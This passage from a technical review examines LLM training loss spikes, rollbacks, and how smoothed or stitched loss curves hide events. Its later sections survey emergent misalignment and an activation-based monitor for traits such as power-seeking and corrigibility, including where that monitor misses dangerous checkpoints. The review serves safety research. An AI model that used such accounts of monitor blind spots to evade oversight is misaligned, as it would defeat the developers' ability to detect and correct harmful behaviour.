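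The choice of checkpoint depended partly on the loss scale. The software multiplied the loss by this large number before computing the gradients, then divided the gradients by it afterwards, so that the model's 16-bit format would not round very small gradients to zero. It reduced the loss scale whenever a gradient grew too large for the format. If the loss scale collapses to zero, the gradients are overflowing however far the software reduces it.

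Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences were correlated with such collapses and with jumps in the size of the last layer's signals. They therefore looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals shrank instead of growing without limit. They could judge the second condition only from training that continued past the checkpoint.

The team also tightened gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3 early in the run, which helped. It replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, but training soon stopped making progress, and the team switched back. Resetting the loss scale helped the run recover from some divergences but not others.

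By the end, the learning rate had followed a jagged, unplanned path, and its changes showed clearly in the held-out loss. A reviewer looking for abrupt changes in that curve would first have to rule out the team's own interventions as causes, which the team's public logbook makes possible. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a forum post about the logbook, describes it as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

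### Marin's failed fixes

In Marin's 32-billion-weight run, resuming from a checkpoint did not get the team past the loss spikes until it changed the model itself. Marin reports that the team first tried to suppress the spikes by cutting the gradient limit from 1.0 to 0.2, then capping unusually large updates, then skipping them. These measures made the spikes milder at best. The team also accidentally switched the cap off for a few thousand steps, which may have made matters worse. By step 80,000, it could no longer avoid the spikes.

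The team decided that the checkpoint at step 80,000 was worth saving and tried to continue from it without changing the model's design. They rebuilt the optimizer's state using the update history from the last good checkpoint, which stabilized the gradients for a few thousand steps before the spikes came back. The team also tried replacing Adam with a newer optimizer called Muon. That run looked promising, but it spiked a little later than before and eventually diverged.

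Adding QK-norm to the weights from step 80,000 worked, and Marin concluded that the instability came from the attention layers, not the optimizer's state.

This is stronger evidence that a spike can be a property of the model than the K2-Horizon episode is, because two changes to the optimizer failed to fix the spike from the same weights, while a change to the attention layers succeeded. It is still not a clean experiment, partly because Marin had not tuned Muon for a model of this size.

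The discarded attempts were short, and Marin leaves them out of the 6.4 trillion tokens it reports for the final model. That is a sensible way to describe the model, but anyone who wants to know how often the recipe failed needs the separate account of what the team tried and abandoned.

### Checkpoints from inside two spikes

LLM360, the open-model project behind the K2 models, has released the most useful material for studying erased branches. It comes from K2-65B, a 65-billion-weight model older than K2-V2 and K2-Horizon. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports many harmless spikes and two "malignant" ones that made the team roll back to earlier checkpoints.

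They suggest that the difference comes from the size of the gradients. A brief spike usually comes with a very large gradient, so clipping limits how far the model moves. A malignant spike can last more than 100 steps, and some of the gradients during that time are small. Clipping doesn't change small gradients, so the model keeps training normally from a bad position. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by changing the clipping limit.

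The team let training continue after each malignant spike and saved the results so that others could study what happened. According to LLM360, the first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. Training returned to normal after a restart from checkpoint 160, but a second spike began on the new branch at checkpoint 186 and lasted about eight checkpoints.

These are long stretches. The main stage of training had 360 checkpoints for 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 3.9 billion tokens each. If the spike checkpoints have the same spacing, the first abandoned branch covers about 130 billion tokens, or 9% of the main stage. (Liu, Tan and colleagues describe it as "a few steps", which is hard to reconcile with 34 checkpoints.)

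For every checkpoint from a spike, LLM360 also released the normal checkpoint with the same number. Researchers can therefore compare two models that share all their training up to checkpoint 160, after which only one went through the spike. This is close to the controlled comparison needed to test the link between spikes and new abilities. LLM360 also published the exact order of the training data, so researchers can check which text was used in each stretch of training.

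### Missing tests of behaviour

A brief search of arXiv and the wider web found no published study that tests a model taken from a loss spike on an erased branch for deception, compliance with harmful requests or dangerous new skills. The search could have missed an obscure or very recent study, and companies may have run such tests privately.

Researchers have tested spike checkpoints for general ability. LLM360 links to the checkpoints' results on its usual benchmarks, and Liu, Tan and colleagues call long spikes "destructive" based on their evaluation. The K2-65B project also publishes its regular checkpoints' answers to a fixed set of prompts. Giving the spike checkpoints the same prompts would be an easy first step towards testing their behaviour.

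Chen and colleagues' work on the "Commandery" passage came closer to examining a model during a spike. They found that small changes of wording, like the one they made to that passage, often brought the loss back to normal. If larger models behave the same way during brief spikes, a test with a few dozen prompts could easily miss a problem. The test would need many versions of each prompt, and it would apply only to spikes like theirs, because a model with an average loss of 5.4 is bad at predicting text almost everywhere.

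Comparing an erased branch with its replacement also requires an estimate of ordinary variation. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), which reports reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, discloses that it excludes an abandoned stretch from step 91 to step 116. After resuming, the researchers re-evaluated the weights from step 90, which passed 426 of 542 tasks, compared with 428 the first time. A gap of two or three tasks between the two branches would therefore not be evidence of a real difference.

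Marin has published a full set of benchmark results for a branch it abandoned, though the reason was the branch's data, not a loss spike. Near the end of training, the team ran 32,000 steps on a final mix of text. The model then scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The test questions had leaked into the training text in a different format, and the model did badly on them in the usual format.

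Marin also found a fault in how it shuffled the text, so it went back to step 160,000 and retrained from there with better shuffling and cleaner mathematics data. It published both models' scores on 19 benchmarks. The retrained model averaged 65.2, compared with 63.0 for the abandoned model, and scored 42.7 on a coding test, compared with 29.3.

The tests covered skills and knowledge, not dangerous behavior, but the team learned things about its data from them that the average training loss had not shown. Marin would not have found the leaked questions if it had ignored the branch after deciding not to release it.

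### Whether an erased branch matters

An erased branch causes no direct harm because nobody used the model, and the developer can still test the model it does release. If a spike damaged the weights, discarding them is the safest way to prevent direct harm.

It is a weaker argument against examining the erased branch. That branch and its replacement come from the same recipe, and small differences in the weights can affect which of them spikes. If the erased branch had developed a harmful tendency, examining it would have shown the team that the recipe can produce one, even if the released model turned out fine. The finding would also be relevant to later models, since developers commonly reuse most of a working setup in the next run. Four of the six K2-Horizon models share one corpus and recipe.

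How much a team can learn from an abandoned branch depends on which checkpoints it tests. Before the spike, the model is much like its replacement, so testing both will mostly give the same results. At the peak of a severe spike, the model may be too damaged for its answers to mean much. If a model with a loss of 5.4 writes something threatening, the text is probably accidental and doesn't reflect a stable tendency.

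The most informative period is after the loss has largely recovered, when the model is competent again but may have settled into a different state. Teams rarely see that period because they stop a bad branch as soon as they can. The branch that spiked at step 84,114, for example, ended before its loss returned to normal.

A clean result would be only mildly reassuring. If a tendency appeared in 5% of branches, a team that tested 40 independent ones would still have about a 13% chance ($0.95^{40}$) of missing it. Branches from the same run share nearly all their history, so 40 of them provide much less evidence than 40 separate runs. A positive result would be more useful, because one reproducible case would show that the recipe can produce the tendency.

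The fact that erased branches never shipped is also no reason to ignore the spikes that a team trained through. The largest K2-Horizon model trained through 154 spike episodes on its accepted trajectory, 41% of all those counted in its pre-training. Most were brief, and the team had good reason to leave them alone, but any lasting effects carried forward into later training.

There is no evidence so far that an erased branch has contained a safety-relevant change, so full safety testing after every rollback would be hard to justify. It would be much easier to start with the K2-65B checkpoints, because their weights are public and each spike checkpoint already has a normal counterpart. Researchers could run existing safety tests on both checkpoints in each pair and look for differences that a general loss of ability cannot explain.

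## Smoothing, thinning and stitching the loss curve

People outside a training team usually see a run's history as a single chart. Whoever draws it may average the loss over many steps, plot only some of the steps, or join the accepted segments and leave out the discarded branches. These choices determine which spikes a reader can see.

### Averaging over time

A running mean replaces the loss $y_t$ at each step with the average of the last $n$ losses:

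$$\bar y_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} y_{t-k}.$$

A spike that raises the loss by $h$ for $d$ steps raises this average by at most $hd/n$, if the spike is no longer than the window. The one-step rise of 0.18 in the K2-Horizon logs would raise a 100-step mean by 0.0018 and a 2,000-step mean by 0.00009.

During the excursion that began at step 84,114, the loss stayed at least 1.1 above its baseline for 151 steps. That would lift a 100-step mean by at least 1.1 and a 2,000-step mean by at least 0.08.

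Averaging also shrinks the noise, but by less than it shrinks a brief spike. If the fluctuations at different steps are independent, an $n$-step mean divides them by $\sqrt{n}$ and a one-step spike by $n$. A spike 15 times the typical fluctuation becomes 1.5 times the remaining fluctuation in a 100-step mean, and about a third of it in a 2,000-step mean, which is too small to pick out. The long excursion would still be about 300 times the noise in the 2,000-step mean. Software would catch that easily, but a person might not, because 0.08 is less than 1% of the height of a chart that runs from 0 to 12.

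A running mean also loses the shape of a short spike. One step at 4.5 above the baseline and 25 steps at 0.18 above it both raise a 2,000-step mean by 0.00225. The K2 Team ignores narrow spikes and restarts after wide ones, a distinction nobody could make from the averaged curve.

The exponential moving average is the other common method:

$$s_t = \alpha s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, y_t .$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the newest loss gets a weight of 1%, and the weights of older losses gradually shrink. The one-step rise of 0.18 lifts this average by 0.0018, the same as for the 100-step mean, but half of the lift remains 69 steps later. A one-step spike then looks like a sudden jump with a slow recovery, which a damaged model would also produce.

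A running median affects spikes differently, removing short ones but following long ones. *K2-Horizon* plots a 201-step running median of the loss for the switch between its two data mixes. A four-step spike disappears from the median completely, but a 151-step excursion would fill most of the window and raise the median. The chart also shows the loss at every step in grey, so readers can still see any spikes the median removes.

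### Plotting some of the steps

Thinning plots only some of the steps, each at its full height. If a chart shows every $n$-th step, a spike lasting $d$ steps has a $d/n$ chance of appearing on it when $d$ is smaller than $n$. For example, a four-step spike has a 4% chance of appearing on a chart of every 100th step. One lasting 151 steps always appears, as one or two points.

*K2-Horizon* has a chart of this kind, which compares four of the smaller models without smoothing. Their accepted trajectories contain 758 spike episodes. If each had lasted four steps, the chart would have plotted points from only about 30 of them. The caption gives the interval, and the chart is meant to compare the overall shapes of the curves, which thinning doesn't impair.

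Another chart in the same report plots the 3.7-billion-weight model's benchmark scores alongside its training loss, but it shows the loss only at the checkpoints the team tested. A brief spike between two checkpoints would not appear on the chart, though it would appear in the released logs.

The table applies each treatment to three events. The four-step spike is 0.2 high, close to the median peak in the first part of the largest K2-Horizon run.

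| Treatment | One step, 0.18 high | Four steps, 0.2 high | 151 steps, at least 1.1 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-step mean | Rises by 0.0018 | Rises by 0.008 | Rises by at least 1.1 |
| 2,000-step mean | Rises by 0.00009 | Rises by 0.0004 | Rises by at least 0.08 |
| Exponential average, $\alpha = 0.99$ | Rises by 0.0018 | Rises by 0.008 | Rises by at least 0.86 |
| 201-step median | Almost no change | Almost no change | Rises by at least 1.1 |
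| Every 100th step | 1% chance of a point | 4% chance | Always at least one point |
| 1,500 random steps out of 210,000 | 0.7% chance | 3% chance | 66% chance |

### What dashboards do by default

The last row of the table corresponds to an optional setting in Weights & Biases (W&B), the service that hosts the K2-Horizon logs. With this setting, a chart shows 1,500 randomly chosen points, which can change between viewings. Even a 151-step excursion would be missing from the chart about a third of the time.

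The default mode, which W&B calls "full fidelity", divides the horizontal axis into buckets and draws a line through the last value in each. If a chart has room for 1,000 points, a run of 210,000 steps puts 210 steps in each bucket, so a one-step spike has a 1 in 210 chance of appearing on the line. W&B also calculates the lowest and highest values in each bucket and can shade the area between them, which would reveal every spike, but the shading is off by default. Users can see every step by zooming in far enough, and they can download the complete history.

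W&B also offers smoothing. Its default smoothing method, according to *Smooth line plots*, is a variant of the exponential average that weights points by their distance along the chart's horizontal axis. The same slider setting therefore averages over ten times as many steps on a chart that covers ten times as many. The raw line stays faintly visible behind the smoothed one unless the user hides it.

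*Smoothing in charts*, from another tracking service, Neptune, describes nearly the reverse behavior, in which charts show the average of each bucket and, by default, shade the range from lowest to highest. The shading disappears when the user applies smoothing. The default smoothing is a backward-looking running mean. At the slider's maximum, its window covers half of the points on the chart, or about 105,000 steps on a chart of 210,000.

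TensorBoard, a free program for viewing training logs, thins the data before drawing a chart. By default it keeps 1,000 values per series, according to the source code of its *scalars plugin*. It picks them at random and revises the choice as the run gets longer, so a spike can be on the chart one day and gone the next. This happened to a user in the forum thread *tensorboard doesnt show all data points*, who lost two peaks overnight from both the chart and the exported data file. The thread's remedy is to raise the limit on retained values.

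Raising the limit changes the smoothing too. Someone in the same thread went from 1,000 values to 3,000 and had to raise the smoothing from 0.99 to 0.999 to get a similar curve. Smoothing is applied per retained value, not per training step. With 1,000 values kept from a 210,000-step run, a spike's effect at 0.99 would take about 14,500 steps to fall by half, compared with 69 steps if every step's value were kept. If a caption gives only the smoothing setting, readers can't tell how much of the run each point covers.

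### Joining the accepted segments

To draw a single loss curve for a run with rollbacks, a team joins the segments of the accepted trajectory at the checkpoints. *K2-V2* calls the result the "clean" run.

Stitching removes any spike on an erased branch, however large, and leaves spikes on the accepted trajectory at full height. Since teams roll back after the spikes that worry them most, stitching tends to remove the large, long events that would have survived averaging. Stitching and averaging the same curve can therefore remove both the small spikes and the severe ones.

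Plotting loss against step number also hides the join. After the excursion at step 84,114, the K2-Horizon run repeated the same step numbers, so the stitched line has no gap. If the horizontal axis showed elapsed time or total compute used, the repeated stretch would appear as a delay.

Both K2 reports disclose what they leave out. *K2-V2* shows its stitched curve beside a histogram of spikes, and the caption explains that the curve omits the erased regions but the histogram includes their spikes. The team first filtered the abandoned segments, keeping only those whose loss had departed significantly from the clean run's baseline, to exclude segments that ended for ordinary reasons such as a hardware failure.

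*K2-Horizon* goes further and marks the peak of every episode on one chart, with blue dots for the accepted trajectory and red crosses for erased branches. It also plots the 151-step excursion and the uneventful replay over the same steps, so readers can see what the stitched curve would have shown them.

Overlapping logs don't always hide something. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-weight model, explains that two of its logs overlap by 100 steps because the checkpoint at step 3,009 was corrupted and training had to resume from step 2,909. Open-1B's run consisted of seven segments, each starting from the latest checkpoint. Its arithmetic is exactly repeatable, so Donaghy and colleagues could check whether stitching removes only duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the repeated steps with those of the originals.

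### Claims of spike-free training

Some reports describe a run as free of spikes, but the strength of that claim depends on what the team counted as a spike and which branches of the run it included.

*Kimi K2* (2025) is the Kimi Team's report on a model with about a trillion weights (unrelated to the K2 models above). It describes pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens "with zero loss spike". According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese-language commentary, the published curve shows the loss at every step, without smoothing or thinning. That is much better evidence than an averaged curve. But the phrase "zero loss spike" leaves unclear how large a jump would have counted, and whether the team ever abandoned a branch.

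The run still needed an intervention called QK-Clip, which acts when the scores in an attention head pass a threshold. According to the commentary, 12.7% of the heads triggered it at least once in the first 70,000 steps, after which every head stayed below the threshold. In a smaller trial without this control, the scores had quickly passed 1,000. The loss curve didn't show the abnormal behavior early in the run because the fix worked.

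The Kimi result appears to support the view that spikes are faults. A very large model acquired its abilities without a visible spike, so spikes can't be necessary for learning them. But a spike-free curve is also poor evidence that the model changed only gradually, because any abrupt change Kimi K2 went through left no upward jump in its loss.

The DeepSeek-V4 models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, which a separate routing component chooses. DeepSeek found that training was steadier when the routing decisions came from a slightly earlier stage than the rest of the computation. When a detector finds a loss spike, the software rolls the run back a short way and switches to this mode. Although the switch happens only after a spike, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) concludes that the method allowed the team to "avert loss spikes" with negligible overhead.

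The detector fires only after the loss has jumped, so the spike did occur, on a branch that the rollback erased. A loss curve stitched together from the accepted trajectory could look perfectly smooth however often the detector fired. An outsider would need to know the number of rollbacks to judge how stable the training had been.

Two reports on small models make claims that are easier to interpret. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a pair of Hindi models, reports "no major loss spikes or rollbacks", which covers any training discarded in a rollback as well as the training shown in the loss curve. "Major" is vague, but the logs are public, so anyone can apply a stricter definition. The report also notes sudden changes in one model's loss and attributes them to changes in the training text.

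*Manacá-1B* (2026), on a Brazilian Portuguese model, reports both zero skipped updates and several loss spikes. The gradient norm mostly stayed near 0.10 but jumped a handful of times, once to 24.5. Each jump came with a loss spike that passed within a step or two. This is more useful than a claim of stability alone, because readers learn both what happened and how the software handled it.

### Why teams smooth, and what they should keep

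Smoothing is reasonable because batch noise can make the loss at a single step misleading. In the final training stage of the model in *Reversible Foundations*, the lowest loss at any step was 1.520. The developers released a checkpoint from about 100 steps later, when the average loss over the latest 100 steps was 1.780. These losses would correspond to the model giving the right token a probability of about 22% and 17%, respectively. The developers quote the average because the single-step minimum would make the model look better than it was.

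Even heavy smoothing doesn't remove the effect of changes in the training text. Donaghy and colleagues plot Open-1B's training loss at every step alongside its 100-step and 2,000-step means and the held-out loss. Between 150 billion and 250 billion tokens, the 2,000-step mean rose from 2.56 to 2.66, which looks as if the model was getting worse. Over the same period, its loss on a fixed set of held-out text fell from 2.65 to 2.61. They attribute the rise to the mix of text in the batches.

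They also fitted a simple downward curve to each series. It accounted for 93% of the variation in the held-out loss but only 71% in the 2,000-step mean of the training loss. They therefore judge progress by the held-out loss and keep the training loss "as a stability diagnostic only".

The K2 Team's small trial runs support the same conclusion. *K2-Horizon* reports that halving the batch size lowered the smoothed training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4% in models of three different widths. On held-out text, the improvement was only 1.1% for the narrowest model and 0.4% for the widest, and the result for the middle one was 0.1% worse.

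Held-out loss can also help show whether a spike did lasting damage. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes two models trained on text and biological data, whose loss spiked several times and recovered without intervention. The developers measured held-out loss at checkpoints before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful deterioration. This is good evidence against general damage, but held-out loss is an average over many examples, so it could hide damage that affects only a few of them.

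It is a poor record of the spikes themselves, because teams measure it only occasionally. The developers of Manacá-1B measured it every 1,000 steps, so a two-step spike had a 0.2% chance of coinciding with a measurement.

Fine detail in the training loss can also reveal problems that spike detectors aren't designed to catch. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 evenly spaced dips in the loss in each phase of training, faintly visible on the published curve. Duplicate documents were at about the same position in each of the 16 parts of the data, and the loss fell whenever the model trained on them. A long enough running mean would have flattened the dips.

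So the fault lies in keeping only the smoothed series. Someone who has an exponential average at every step can in principle recover the original losses:

$$y_t = \frac{s_t - \alpha s_{t-1}}{1-\alpha}.$$

But with $\alpha = 0.99$, this calculation can multiply rounding errors by up to 199. If the log keeps three decimal places, the recovered loss can be off by 0.1, more than half the height of the one-step spike. With two decimal places, the error can reach 1. No calculation can recover the points that thinning dropped or the branches that stitching left out. At four bytes a step, the unsmoothed loss for all 450,000 pre-training steps of the largest K2-Horizon model takes up 1.8 megabytes.

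## Watching for changes that the loss does not show

Even if a team keeps the raw loss for every step on every branch, it has only one number per step. For the largest K2-Horizon model, that number is an average over 33,554,432 tokens, so a large change in the loss on a few tokens hardly affects it.

### What an average leaves out

If the loss on a share $f$ of the tokens changes by $\delta$ and the rest stays the same, the training loss changes by

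$$\Delta L = f\,\delta .$$

If a model suddenly lost a skill, the probability it gives to the right token might fall from 90% to 1% wherever the skill applies. The loss on those tokens would rise by $\ln 90$, or about 4.5. If they made up about 1.2% of each K2-Horizon batch (400,000 tokens), the training loss would rise by 0.054. With typical fluctuations of 0.012, the spike score would be about 4.5, just below the detector's threshold of 5.

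If the skill were as rare as the sums considered earlier (one token in 10,000), losing it would raise the training loss by only 0.00045.

Averaging over many steps reduces the noise, but a shift that small would need an average over roughly $(0.06/0.00045)^2$, or 17,800, steps to stand out by the same margin. Ordinary training also lowers the loss over that time. In the second data stage, the loss fell from 1.01 to 0.98 in about 190,000 steps, or roughly 0.003 per 17,800 steps. That is about six times the size of the shift, so the team would see a slightly slower decline and have no reason to suspect anything.

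Held-out loss is less noisy and could show a shift of 0.00045, but it also reflects everything else the model has gained or lost since the last measurement, and small gains elsewhere can cancel out the increase from one lost skill. Scoring the affected tokens separately would solve this, since their average loss would rise by the full 4.5, but it is hard to know in advance which tokens to group together.

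### Grammar learning in BERT

Some changes affect enough of the text to show in the total loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied one such change in BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a noun and the adjective that describes it. They measured this by inferring each sentence's grammatical structure from the attention patterns and comparing it with the sentence's parse in a standard set of newspaper text.

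In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The specialised heads appeared abruptly at the start of that drop. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

The researchers tested whether the heads were necessary by adding a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. Models trained with the penalty throughout never showed the jump in grammatical ability, and their final loss was higher.

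The loss curve alone would have shown two separate changes as a single drop. A spike detector would not have flagged that drop or the induction-head bump, because the loss went down in both cases.

The same experiments are a reason to be careful about intervening during a transition. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the model, although the advantage faded with longer training. The worst results came from lifting the penalty at around step 6,000, when a competing strategy was forming. A team that changes the data or the learning rate after a spike can't tell from the loss whether a similar transition is under way. But lowering the learning rate is much less targeted than penalizing particular attention patterns, so the risk may be smaller in practice.

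### Splitting the loss into parts

Naomi Saphra, who worked on the BERT study, later helped develop POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), a method for finding changes that the total loss hides. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) describes the method, which tracks the loss on each token separately and then splits each change in that loss according to how the weights moved.

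The second split matters because predicting one token can require several skills. For example, to get a digit of a sum right, a model has to add the digits in that column and sometimes carry a 1 from the previous column.

Between two checkpoints, the weights move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. For a direction $b$, which is a fixed combination of weights, the movement along $b$ changes the loss on token $x$ by about

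$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle .$$

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. The full method also corrects for curvature, but this made little difference. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.1, the loss falls by 0.2. If the slope along another direction is 1.5 and the weights also move by 0.1 along it, that movement raises the loss by 0.15. The token's ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.05.

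At intervals through the run, the software finds the direction in which the loss has the sharpest curvature, excluding directions it has already chosen. It then discards any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run. For each remaining direction, it adds up the changes in each token's loss along that direction to form a curve, then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

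Kangaslahti and her co-authors first tried this on a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 digits of its answers along 50 directions. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but did not isolate carrying, since carries made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, carries made up 97% of the purest group.

They also counted the groups whose fastest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. About 36% of the POLCA groups met this condition, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. Because their rule finds the sharpest bend in each curve, and every curve has one, the figure shows that many groups changed late but not how abruptly.

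Their second model had 40 million weights and learned from English Wikipedia. Its groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the loss on one group tended to rise when the loss on another fell, so the changes would partly cancel out in an average. One of these groups contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, like "the capital" in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar-looking phrases that do not, such as items in a list.

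None of these skills would worry a safety team, and the method would be hard to use on a large run. Finding the directions takes a lot of compute, and random directions don't work as a substitute because only 3% of their groups changed late. The method also needs frequent checkpoints. The Wikipedia experiment took measurements every 200 steps, or about 1.6 million tokens. The K2 Team usually keeps checkpoints of its largest model about 168 billion tokens apart.

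### A rule learned and then lost

A model can also lose an ability during ordinary training. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it gave "she" a higher probability than "he" after a phrase with a girl's name, such as "Sue cried because". The model did so on 94% of new examples by step 925, but on almost none by step 3,500. The reversal was not visible in the loss curve.

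The model had not forgotten how such sentences work, since it still chose "he" after "Tom cried because". "He" was more common in the web text overall, and the model's general preference for it grew until it outweighed the evidence of the name. The researchers tracked this contest with the margin

$$\ln p(\text{she}) - \ln p(\text{he}),$$

averaged over a separate set of prompts with girls' names. In both runs where this measure was reliable, the margin fell below zero within 100 steps of the collapse in behaviour.

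Whether the rule survived depended on how often the text supported it. In children's stories, where "she" regularly follows a girl's name, the model kept the rule in all nine runs. When the researchers replaced every such "she" with "he", the rule disappeared. Adding supporting examples to the web text did not bring it back, even at many times the level that sustained it in the stories.

The effect also occurs in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The pronoun rule appeared early in every Pythia model that Li and Sreedhar tested, then collapsed in the smaller ones. Models with 410 million weights or more kept it. Larger models might still lose rarer rules in the same way, but this experiment doesn't test that.

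A test at step 925 would have given the wrong answer about the final model, and nothing in the loss would have given anyone a reason to repeat it. The limits Barez and colleagues see in intermediate tests therefore apply to good behaviour too, because a refusal to help with something harmful may be temporary.

### Benchmark scores that fell without a spike

The K2 Team saw something similar in a much larger model, with 3.7 billion weights. After pre-training, the team trained it further on more carefully chosen text, a stage called mid-training. *K2-Horizon* reports that 20,000 steps into the first part of this stage, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points. Its score on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 15 points, or roughly 200 of the 1,319 test problems. The loss did not spike at the same time.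 By the next checkpoint the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop.

The 375-billion-weight model had a similar but briefer problem in the last part of mid-training. Its scores on a set of reasoning puzzles and a set of short programming tasks fell sharply and recovered by the next checkpoint, again with no noticeable change in the loss. The spike detector found no episodes on the accepted trajectory in that part of the run.

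The team does not explain these drops. The model may have changed for a while, or it may have started formatting its answers in a way the scoring program didn't recognise. Marin's leaked mathematics questions showed that format can lower a model's score by many points. Reading the answers from the affected checkpoint would be the quickest way to tell. Either way, the model's behaviour changed without a change in its average prediction error. The K2 monitor tracks only the training loss, so it would not have alerted an engineer. The team noticed the drops because it tested checkpoints regularly, and it could have missed them completely if it had tested half as often.

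Regular tests are easier to interpret if the team knows what to expect. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerged in a fairly consistent order across models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, even when their families and training data differed. It suggests using its tasks to check whether a model is developing abilities ahead of or behind schedule. This would help a team notice an unusually early skill, but only if the tasks tested for that skill.

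### A transition across model sizes

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports a transition that does not show in loss curves, though it compares models of different sizes rather than moments in a run. It covers 63 models from 16 families, using a commonsense reasoning benchmark and a truthfulness benchmark. In many families, going up one size among the small models improved reasoning but lowered truthfulness. Beyond some size, both improved together. Across eight Pythia models, the loss followed a smooth curve as size increased.

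The finding supports the general point that the relationship between two abilities can change without any sign in the loss. It does not show whether any single model goes through such a change during training.

The result for Pythia is also uncertain. Amin puts the switch at about 3.5 billion weights, with a plausible range from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. Yet the near-perfect negative correlation reported for the family covers all eight models, including two well above 3.5 billion. The paper's explanation depends partly on dividing both scores by model width, which Amin acknowledges can create a positive correlation where none exists. Running the same two benchmarks on Pythia's published checkpoints would test whether anything similar happens within a single training run.

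### Reading misalignment from activations

The changes described so far are mostly in grammar, arithmetic and general ability. The closest evidence on harmful behaviour comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. In the best-known example, reported in 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

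The loss contains some information about emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell. A detector that flags only upward jumps in the loss would therefore tend to miss it.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

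For each trait, they gave the original model five instructions to display it and five to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. This produced 150 sets of activations for each kind of instruction. They averaged the activations for each kind, and the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction $d$ for the trait.

During further training, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and averages the activations into $\bar h$. Its position on each trait, relative to the start of training, is

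$$\Delta s = (\bar h_{\text{now}} - \bar h_{\text{start}})\cdot d .$$

A statistical model uses the seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers. The researchers calibrated it on runs where they had already measured the behaviour. The monitor flags a checkpoint if the predicted rate is above 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on four sets of training data and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The researchers also built monitors from other signals, including the training loss.

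| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 4 of 217 (1.8%) | 5 of 251 (2.0%) | 0.989 |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) | 0.939 |
| Overall change in activations | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) | 0.763 |
| Overall change in weights | 109 (50.2%) | 42 (16.7%) | 0.760 |

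AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The training loss monitor does better than guessing, perhaps because the loss falls over the same steps in which misalignment rises, but it missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints. The comparison puts the loss monitor at a slight disadvantage, because it used only the loss at the checkpoint's own step, and an average over several steps would have been less noisy.

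The trait monitor gives little advance warning. In 24 test runs that became dangerous, it gave a warning before the behaviour changed in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It is mainly a way to decide, using little compute, when to run fuller tests.

The monitor seems to respond to harmful content and not just to any further training. In a control experiment, the researchers trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or sensible answers. Models trained on dangerous answers gave misaligned answers 7% to 26% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for models trained on sensible ones. In one model, sensible training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did. Even so, across all these runs the monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

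The results depend heavily on calibration. All the main runs used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the same monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model it had not been calibrated for, though recalibration cut the miss rate to 16%. It also failed on models that were misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not make it reliable on those.

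Pre-training would be even harder to monitor, because the monitor compares a model with a finished, well-behaved version of itself, and no such version exists early in pre-training. The directions would also need to be updated often, because the model's internal representations are still forming. The researchers did not test pre-training or reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether a spike in a large pre-training run hides misalignment.

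### Doubts about emergent misalignment

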